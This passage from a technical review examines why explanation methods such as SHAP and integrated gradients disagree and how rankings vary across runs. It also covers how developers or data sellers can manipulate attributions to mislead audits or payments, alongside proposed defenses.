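The experimental results fit this explanation. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure local slopes, agreed strongly on the tabular data. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which are identical for a linear model with a zero baseline, also agreed strongly. But the two slope methods disagreed strongly with the other two, even for logistic regression. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same predefined regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

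Sampling error probably contributed little, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the scores settled and, for COMPAS, used all 128 coalitions in KernelSHAP. The low agreement therefore mainly shows that the methods measure different things, so they have no single true explanation in common. This weakens the suggestion by Krishna and colleagues that disagreement may grow with model complexity because the true explanation becomes harder to compute.

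In an online survey, 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, compared pairs of conflicting COMPAS explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7 percent of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date, an explanation that matched their intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

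Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent of survey responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or expressed no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure matches 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met disagreement in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows the problem with choosing by rules of thumb, since a factor such as a method's publication date has no bearing on whether the method answers the question at hand.

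### Repeated runs of one method

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, looked for disagreement within a single method. They trained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets. They then kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, each time drawing a new background sample of 100 records, a size SHAP's own tutorials often use. In separate runs, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and changed the random seed used to train the model.

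The top features were least stable on Give Me Some Credit, a loan-default dataset with ten features. For a transformer model with randomly sampled backgrounds, two runs disagreed on the set of top three features 49 percent of the time and on the single top feature 43 percent of the time. On two small datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs.

The scores themselves changed little. On the loan-default data, the average distance between an explanation based on 100 records and one based on the full training set was 0.006 to 0.010, measured across all ten features in units of predicted probability. If two features have credits of 0.021 and 0.019, an error of that size can swap their ranks. A stability test based only on the size of the changes would miss these swaps, which matter because many users see only a ranked list.

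The calculation covered every coalition of the ten features, so the variation likely comes from the background sample. This variation is noise if the 100 sampled records are meant to represent the whole training population, because the result is then an estimate with some error. If the analyst deliberately chose those 100 records as the reference, the result is exact for that reference, and using a different sample changes the quantity being calculated.

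Replacing the background records with 100 representative points from K-means clustering made repeated runs much more consistent. But it also changed the baseline, and the explanations moved away from those based on the full training set. For a decision tree on the loan-default data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons with a K-means background, but in only 6 percent with random samples.

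Hwang and colleagues found that, on the loan-default data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. They also found that the training seed generally caused more disagreement than the background sample on the two smaller datasets, while the background sample caused more on the two larger ones.

### Accurate models that rank features differently

When features are correlated, two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), proves that no single ranking can describe all such models. It concerns global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and defines three properties of a ranking:

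- Faithful: if feature $j$ has a higher importance score than feature $k$ in a model, the ranking for that model puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense that the scores add up to the output.)

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. One trained model gives them importance scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A complete ranking has to put one feature first. A stable ranking puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. This proof applies to any importance score.

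One premise of the argument is that training can produce models with opposite rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable when two correlated features are interchangeable in the data and training favors neither. Each order is then equally likely, so two independently trained models disagree half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

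The result is weaker when the features have different effects. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking flipped in 48 percent of comparisons, but in another experiment in the same paper with the same correlation and effects, it never flipped. The point at which rankings become stable evidently depends on details such as the data and the training settings.

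Rankings can also reverse when the scores differ only slightly. For gradient-boosted trees, an idealized formula predicts that the favored feature in a correlated pair gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho=0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.3, but in simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values cannot prevent reversals when the features are fully interchangeable. Their experiment does not test this claim directly, because it used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, as they acknowledge. Conditional values can still make a reversal much smaller. For two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, as in the earlier example, replacing the model $f=x_1$ with $g=x_2$ reverses the order of their credits under both marginal and conditional values.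 At the input $(1,1)$, the gap between the credits is 1 with marginal values but only 0.2 with conditional values.

Stability is a reasonable requirement for a scientist who wants to learn which variables matter in general, but it matters less to an applicant rejected by one particular model. Caraker and colleagues call a SHAP-based discrimination audit a coin flip when a proxy for a protected attribute is correlated with another feature of similar importance. Their description applies when an auditor uses one trained model to judge the training procedure. An audit of a deployed model concerns only that model, and if a retrained version relies on different features, its attributions should differ too.

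### Averaging and training for agreement

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over independently trained models, a method they call DASH. Interchangeable features get nearly equal averages, so the analyst reports them as tied and gives up completeness. Because the averages are rarely exactly equal, the analyst needs a statistical test to decide which features count as tied.

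In simulations with groups of five correlated features, rankings from single models flipped in 16 to 19 percent of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3 and 4 percent. Recalculating SHAP values on resampled data for a single model did not help, because resampling addresses estimation error, whereas the disagreement came from training.

The number of models required depends on how close two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To get the order right about 95 percent of the time, the analyst needs approximately

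$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the most unstable pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the ratio was about 0.15 and the formula gives roughly 120 models.

An attribution averaged over models describes the training procedure but may not describe any one model. If half the models use only income and half use only debt, the average gives both features equal importance even though no model uses both. A lender can report this average when discussing its modeling approach, but needs the deployed model's own attribution to explain a decision.

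Averaging attributions from different specifications is harder to justify. By linearity, averaging two sets of Shapley values gives the Shapley values of the average game. For the model $f=x_1$ above, averaging the marginal credits (1 and 0) with the conditional ones (0.6 and 0.4) gives 0.8 and 0.2, which describe neither what the model uses nor how informative each feature is about its prediction. An average over baselines is easier to interpret because it corresponds to a reference distribution that the analyst can name.

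Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent disagreement during training. Their method, described in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, minimizes a combination of prediction error and disagreement between two explanation methods:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\left[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $s$ and $p$ are the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would penalize agreement.)

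They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets to make gradients agree with integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ordered the same way rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also rose between methods outside the training objective, from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME. Random rankings would agree on 50 percent of pairs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks were still more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

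The training changes the model that the methods explain. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a gradient matches the average gradient along a path most easily when the model is close to linear. A smoother model may be worth a small loss of accuracy, but training one does not settle which explanation was right for the original model. It also does not remove disagreement between baselines, which occurs even in the linear loan model.

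### Error bars and several baselines

Error bars are useful if they are labeled with the source of variation they cover. Intervals from repeated coalition samples cover one part of the estimation error, those from repeated background samples cover another, and those from retrained models cover differences in training. None of them covers a choice such as the one between marginal and conditional values.

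The confidence interval around the difference between two features' credits indicates how reliable their ranking is. The standard error of that difference can be estimated from its spread across the background records, and it halves when the number of records quadruples. Using more records can add substantial computation. Explaining 9,000 loan cases with 100 background records took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and five repetitions took five times as long.

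When several baselines are reasonable, a sensitivity analysis can show which conclusions depend on the choice. Suppose another loan applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 5. With the accepted applicant at (3, 1) as the baseline, income receives −2 and debt −12. With the one at (7, 4), income receives −10 and debt −3. In both comparisons, low income and high debt lowered the score, but debt mattered more in the first and income in the second. The lender could report that both factors lowered the score without ranking them.

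The two comparisons share no such conclusion for the earlier applicant. The robustness metric for data values serves a similar purpose when the choice of performance measure is uncertain. Choosing the list of baselines before seeing results makes the analysis more credible.

### A procedure for diagnosing disagreement

Sarpong and Commey build such disclosures into a ten-item reporting checklist:

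| Part of the checklist | Items to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output being explained; the features and how they are grouped; the baseline or reference distribution |
| The method | The value function; the path or sampling design; the axioms satisfied; the approximation error, sample size and seeds |
| The evidence | A check that the attribution depends on what the model learned; a measure of faithfulness or stability; the known failures that apply |

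The usual check in the last row is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. If the attribution barely changes, it cannot reflect what the model learned.

They also propose a sequence for investigating two conflicting attributions:

1. Check that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a calculation with more samples.
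4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the earlier steps matches.

The six-method comparison by Krishna and colleagues stops at step 2 because most of the methods compute different quantities. Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs with random backgrounds pass step 2, and the problem appears at step 3. The sequence has no step for checking that both attributions explain the same trained model. Such a step would catch the disagreements that Caraker and colleagues study. Two exact Shapley calculations that use the same model, players, value function and weights must agree, so any remaining difference points to a programming error.

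The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and one of its examples may miss a source of error. The example describes a credit model explained with an exact tree algorithm and 1,000 reference records from the training data, and it reports no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 records, but if they are meant to represent the whole training population, the result is still an estimate.

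Disagreement between methods with different specifications can reveal something about the model when the difference between the specifications is known. For example, the earlier models $x_1x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $\max(x_1,x_2)$ have identical Shapley credits but different leave-one-out values. An analyst who compares the two methods can tell whether the features depend on each other, act separately or duplicate each other. So Sarpong and Commey go too far when they also argue that such disagreement reflects the specification choices, not the model.

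### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

If several value functions seem suitable, an analyst might choose the one with the best benchmark scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores match what people find useful. They compared eight Shapley variants on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and payment fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

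In each review, the participant saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest credits and short written reasons based on them. The participant then judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The interface stayed the same, and only the value function behind the credits changed.

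The table compares the results with insertion scores, a common benchmark that measures how quickly the model regains confidence as features are restored in order of importance. Higher is better. The other columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation, and for clarity, 1 is the average across explanations.

| How absent features get their values | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
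|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered cases with a target output | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

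Participants found the two variants with the highest insertion scores the least clear, and the variant they rated clearest tied for the lowest insertion score. In a statistical analysis of individual cases, none of the standard benchmarks predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

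No variant reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. Confidence rose most with the conditional values, the altered cases and the mean baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason for concern, but a direct test for automation bias would compare how often people follow wrong predictions with and without an explanation.

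The study held more of the specification fixed than most comparisons do, but approximation error still differed between variants. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each variant's Shapley values. The network identified the correct top feature 80 to 90 percent of the time for most variants, but only 63 percent of the time for conditional values and 53 percent for the altered cases. These two variants had the least accurate approximations, yet they raised participants' confidence the most.

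Benchmark scores and clarity ratings cannot show which value function is right for a task. An explanation may be clear but address the wrong question, and an insertion score depends on the test's own rule for replacing absent features.

### Matching the value function to the question

An analyst can avoid many disagreements by choosing the question first. Any published attribution should identify the trained model, the output, the players, the weights and the estimation error. The table lists what else readers need to know for some common questions.

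| Question | Suitable value function | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this case score differently from that one? | Output with absent features taken from the other case | The comparison case, why it was chosen, and results for other reasonable choices |
| Why does this output differ from the average for a group? | Marginal | The group, the number of background records, and how common impossible inputs are |
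| Which features carry information about the prediction? | Conditional | How the conditional distributions were estimated, and any listed features that the model does not use |
| How do real-world causes contribute, including indirectly? | Causal | The assumed causal order or graph, and any assumed hidden causes |
| Which features guarantee this prediction? | 1 if the present features guarantee it, otherwise 0 | The inputs considered possible, and whether the check was exact or based on a sample |
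| Which components support this ability? | Task performance with absent components ablated | The substitute activations, and whether later layers could respond |
| Which training examples improve the model? | Test performance after retraining on each subset | The performance measure, the training procedure, and the treatment of very small subsets |

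## Can someone obtain a preferred attribution by controlling the setup?

Disclosing a specification helps less when the person who chose it wanted a particular result. A lender under audit for discrimination would like race and sex to receive little credit. A data seller whose payment depends on a Shapley value would like that value to be high. Both control part of the game. The lender may control the model, the reported scores or the background data, and the seller may control the data and the names under which it arrives. (An analyst who is free to choose the performance measure can also search for a favorable one, as described earlier.)

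### Control of the model

A developer can choose a model's outputs for unrealistic, off-manifold inputs without changing any real decision. Suppose sex and one harmless feature are the only players, the empty coalition is worth 0 and the full coalition is worth 10. The credit for sex is then

$$\phi_{\text{sex}}=5+\frac{v(\{\text{sex}\})-v(\{\text{other}\})}{2}$$

Both values in the numerator come from inputs that mix two people's features. If such mixtures never occur in practice, the developer can make the model output 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Sex then receives no credit and the harmless feature receives all 10.

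Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this freedom to hide discrimination. Their models decided realistic cases purely by a sensitive feature, such as race, but switched to a harmless feature for inputs that looked artificial. SHAP then ranked something other than the sensitive feature first for 84 percent of cases in COMPAS, 85 percent in a German credit dataset and 100 percent in a dataset on crime in American communities. Using two harmless features worked less well, at 67 and 71 percent on the two datasets tested, because the two features had to share a fixed total attribution. The disguised models also sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial, so they agreed with the openly biased models on only 75 to 91 percent of test cases.

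Choosing a different background sample would not have protected an auditor from this trick. The disguise was designed for a background of 10 representative points, but it worked equally well with 5 or 15, and better with a baseline of zeros. Comparing real outcomes by race would have exposed these particular models immediately, because race alone determined their intended decisions. In a less extreme case, a gap in outcomes could have an innocent cause, and auditors use attributions to check whether it does.

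Realistic reference samples are a more direct defense. The conditional value function uses only the model's outputs for inputs that can occur, so the disguise has no effect in the exact game. The RelShap experiments showed that an estimated distribution can still produce some impossible inputs. Conditional values can also make an honest lender look guilty, as described earlier.

A survey by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, lists combining several explanation methods as another defense. Slack and colleagues provide some support for this, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, and models disguised against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But a developer who expects both methods could try to disguise a model against both.

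### Control of the reported scores

A company that distributes someone else's model can change its results without modifying the model. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) studies a distributor that reassigns scores among the people in a batch to favor one group. The table shows a small example.

| Applicant | Model's score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.9 | 0.5 |
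| First man | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second woman | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second man | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The women's average falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the men's rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the overall average stays the same. Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values give sex no credit for such a change, because each coalition's value in their game is an average over a whole batch, and reassigning scores within a batch doesn't change its average.

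The proof relies on an unusual kind of model, in which a person's score depends on who else is in the batch, and an auditor can look for signs of this. If the first woman's record goes through the system alone, she has nobody to exchange scores with, so her score is 0.9. Her credits therefore add up to +0.3, the difference between 0.9 and the average of 0.6, although her reported score was 0.1 below that average. A conditional value function computed from the reported scores would also reveal the exchange, because knowing that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected score from 0.6 to 0.4.

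The SHAP software often gave sex substantial credit as well, because its estimates differ from the idealized averages in the proof. On the German credit data, it ranked sex first for 67.1 percent of cases when the distributor reassigned scores throughout the list. When the distributor reassigned only the top 15 percent of scores, it ranked sex first for 1.7 percent of cases and second for another 25.8 percent. The narrower change could matter just as much if only the highest-scoring applicants receive loans.

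*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) replaced these reassignments with many small random exchanges and reports that the protected feature's SHAP score fell to effectively zero. However, it tested only two small datasets, with 520 and 1,000 records, and did not test any defenses.

Their exchanges also changed standard fairness measures. For a logistic regression on diabetes data, one setting reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of favorable outcomes from 0.47 to −0.01. But for a neural network on the credit data, five of six settings slightly widened the gap. A smaller gap also may not be deceptive, because if the altered scores decide who gets a loan, the outcomes are more equal. The audit is misleading if the auditor sees the altered scores while lending decisions use the original ones, which could happen if the manipulator controls only the reporting system.

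Yuan and Dasgupta suggest two consistency checks as a defense. An auditor could submit the same record alone and in several batches to see whether its score changes, and could compare the reported scores with those that applicants received. The first check does not work for systems that rank people against one another, because their scores can legitimately depend on the group.

### Control of the background data

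A company that chooses the comparison cases can distort an audit even if it hasn't tampered with the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which an auditor already knows that a model treats two groups differently and wants to find out why. The auditor compares members of one group with members of the other and averages the credits over all the pairs. By efficiency, these averages add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of records from each group.

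Suppose a model scores women who own homes −2 and everyone else 0. An auditor compares one of these women with a sample of men. Sex receives the whole −2 when the man also owns a home. When he doesn't, sex and homeownership receive −1 each, because the penalty requires both being a woman and owning a home. If half of all men own homes, sex receives an average of −1.5 with a representative sample, but only −1 with a sample that has no homeowners. An auditor who looked only at the men's scores could not tell the two samples apart, because all the men score 0.

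The selection works here because sex interacts with homeownership. If the model added up a separate effect for each feature, sex would receive the same credit whichever men were chosen as the baseline.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 tests with neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model, using 200 records from each group. The median reduction in the sensitive feature's score was about 90 percent on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and about 50 percent on census income and community crime data, where the largest reduction on each was about 90 percent. In one census example, sex went from the most negative score to sixth place. Picking the most favorable of many random samples was less effective.

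The simulated auditor ran two statistical tests that compared the model's outputs for the sample with its outputs for the whole group. The tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent and consistently failed to detect the selection. An auditor could also compare the inputs, such as the share of homeowners, but would need information the company withheld in this scenario. The study covered only marginal values and focused mainly on one sensitive feature.

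The simplest remedy is for the auditor to draw the background sample at random from all the records. This prevents the company from choosing the sample, provided that the records are complete and genuine. The table compares this and other checks.

| Check | Special behavior on artificial inputs | Reassigned scores | Selected background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor draws the background sample | Does not help | Does not help | Works if the full records are genuine |
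| Conditional value function | Works if the samples are realistic | Works if it uses the scores people received | Does not help if the company selected the data |
| Test of the sample's outputs | Does not help | Does not help | Missed the selection in the experiments |
| Same record in different batches | Does not help | Works unless scores should depend on the group | Does not help |

### Control of the test cases

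For training data, the test set plays a role similar to the background sample, because a contributor's Shapley value for accuracy is an average over the test cases. Suppose one hospital's data lets a model diagnose disease A, and another's lets it diagnose disease B. If half the test cases concern each disease, each hospital gets half the credit. If 80 percent concern disease A, the first hospital gets 80 percent of the credit, although neither hospital's data has changed.

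*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which each party submits training data and a test set, and pays according to how much the resulting model improves on that test set. A party could pay less by submitting a test set that understates the improvement it expects. To discourage this, the market returns a model that performs well only on the submitted task. If the test set is shared instead, the organizer can choose it before contributors submit data and keep it secret, so nobody can tailor data to it.

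### Copies under several names

Suppose two sellers hold the same information, which is worth 1 to a buyer. In any order of arrival, the first seller contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one seller appears under two names, there are three players, each with a one-third chance of arriving first. Each name receives 1/3, so the seller with two names collects 2/3 instead of 1/2.

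Under the Banzhaf value, by contrast, a seller who adds a second name still receives 1/2 in total. A name contributes only when no other name is present, and the weight on that case falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when a third player joins, so each of the seller's two names receives 1/4. Leave-one-out gives both sellers 0 even before the second name is added, because either seller can replace the other.

| Names the seller uses | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Banzhaf total, scaled so all payments add up to 1 | Leave-one-out total |
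|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 0 |

Banzhaf's protection against copying has two weaknesses. First, the honest seller's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after the first copy, so a copier can hurt a rival without losing anything. Second, a buyer with a fixed budget has to rescale the values, which makes copying exactly as profitable as under Shapley.

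Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove more general versions of these results. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original, and that a player contributes less to a larger coalition than to any smaller one within it. Under these assumptions, copying never lowers a player's Shapley total. Only the first of the player and its copies to join a coalition contributes, so copying shifts weight toward small coalitions, where contributions are larger. In one of their examples, a player contributes 3 when alone and an average of 2 and 1 to coalitions of one and two others. One copy raises the player's Shapley total from 2 to 7/3 and leaves the Banzhaf total at 2. After $k$ copies, the Banzhaf total is the original value times $(k+1)/2^k$, so copying never raises it.

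The Shapley result requires diminishing returns. If two sellers' data are useful only in combination, each seller receives 1/2. If one of them then makes a copy, the game becomes the glove game described earlier, and the copier's total falls to 1/3.

Ohrimenko and colleagues discourage copying with a participation fee. Every name must submit a task and pay to take part, and the fee offsets what the copy earns. Their proof assumes that the data are complementary, meaning that each contribution grows as others join. Copying such data is less tempting even without a fee, as the glove game shows.

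### Splitting data among shell identities

A seller can also gain without copying anything, by splitting its data between two names. Burnat and Davidson's *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two sellers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing separately. Each seller's Shapley payment is 1/2. If one seller splits its data and the buyer needs all three parts, each name receives 1/3, so that seller collects 2/3. This example proves that no payment rule can both pay every reported name its exact Shapley value and prevent sellers from profiting from false names.

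With $n$ sellers whose data are all necessary, dividing one seller's data among $k$ names multiplies that seller's Shapley payment by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

Each extra name adds less to a seller's share than the one before. With two sellers, the second name adds 1/6 and the third adds 1/12, so a fee of 0.1 per extra name would make a third name unprofitable. A seller does not gain from these splits under raw Banzhaf values, but rescaling the values to a fixed budget restores the gain. If the parts have separate, additive values, splitting changes nothing under either rule.

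Lee, Liu, Tang and Zhang proposed Faithful Group Shapley in 2025 to counter sellers who split data among shell companies. As Burnat and Davidson describe it, the method first values each piece of data and then pays each group the sum of its pieces' values. Moving pieces between shell companies does not change the seller's total. The guarantee assumes that the data itself stays fixed, so it does not cover copies, paraphrases or synthetic variants.

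Consistency also does not determine which amount is right. In the example with three necessary pieces, the seller with two pieces has no reason to split because the method always pays what a split would have earned. The seller receives 2/3 whether it uses one name or two.

Burnat and Davidson's method, the quotient semivalue, instead changes what counts as a player. It groups submitted items that appear to be copies or close variants, then treats each group as one player, keeping a single representative item for the valuation. A second rule divides the group's credit among the names that submitted its items. If the grouping is correct and false names cannot increase a seller's share within a group, a seller gains nothing by using them.

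The test used synthetic data from eight sellers with 60 examples each. The table shows the manipulating seller's payment as a multiple of the honest payment.

| Manipulation | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Quotient Shapley, using similarity | Quotient Shapley, with true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three names, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

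The market can detect copies by comparing examples, but the comparison doesn't show whether two accounts with different data have the same owner. Identical data doesn't prove common ownership either, because two independent sellers may have collected the same material. To stop a seller from dividing data among several accounts without copying it, the market needs evidence about the accounts, such as verified identities or license records.

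Grouping too aggressively can increase the gain from splitting. With a loose similarity threshold, the method merged data from unrelated honest sellers, and the gain from a pure split rose to 1.84. The right threshold also depended on the type of data. On images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78. The image and text experiments had only four sellers with 50 examples each.

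### Manipulation in distributed learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals each train a shared model on their own records and send only the resulting model changes to a central server. The server therefore has to estimate each participant's contribution without access to the records.

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues described data overvaluation, in which a participant keeps a single identity but exaggerates the apparent value of its data. According to Burnat and Davidson, they showed that this is possible under Shapley, Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out values. Neither changing the weights nor checking identities is therefore enough to prevent it.

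Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied a participant that adds a small amount of synthetic data to its training, mainly for classes missing from its own data. They used three image datasets and three network designs, with ten participants who each held only some of the classes. The manipulation raised the chosen participant from last place to between second and seventh, as ranked by a version of the Shapley value for federated learning. Participants that already ranked high gained little. Leave-one-out scores also shifted in the manipulator's favor.

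The server's only defense in the tests was to discard updates that differed sharply from the rest. At most 2 percent of the updates it flagged came from the manipulator, compared with 10 percent if it had flagged updates at random.

Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1, although Gao and colleagues say that the manipulation preserves accuracy. In the combination with the largest rise, the participant moved from tenth to sixth place. Some of that credit may have been deserved, since synthetic examples of missing classes can be useful. The combination with the largest fall is stronger evidence of a false score, because the participant moved from tenth to seventh while the shared model got worse.

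### How realistic are these threats?

Copying and splitting are the easiest of the manipulations to imagine in practice. A seller can open a second account and upload the same file without knowing any machine learning, and Burnat and Davidson note that false names are an old problem in auctions and computer networks. Copying and splitting are profitable only where a market bases payments on values like these and does little to verify its sellers' identities.

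The company could also plausibly select the background data, because it does not need to alter its model and privacy rules give it a respectable reason to control which records it releases. The disguised models of Slack and colleagues require more planning, because the developer has to anticipate how the auditor will generate artificial inputs. Reassigning scores requires access to whole batches of results and knowledge of each person's sex or race, and the federated attack requires a ready-made image generator.

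The auditors in the experiments checked less than a determined investigator would. They mostly looked at attributions, a few fairness measures or the distribution of outputs, and did not question staff, inspect code or trace individual decisions. The datasets were also small by current standards, so the measured effects don't reliably show how much a manipulator could gain in a large commercial system.

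None of the attack studies documents a company or data seller using these methods outside an experiment. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because a successful manipulation produces an ordinary-looking attribution and outsiders rarely see the data behind it. Some of the same distortions arise without intent to deceive. If two archives sell the same news articles under separate contracts, a third archive with those articles loses as much of its share as it would to one seller using two names.
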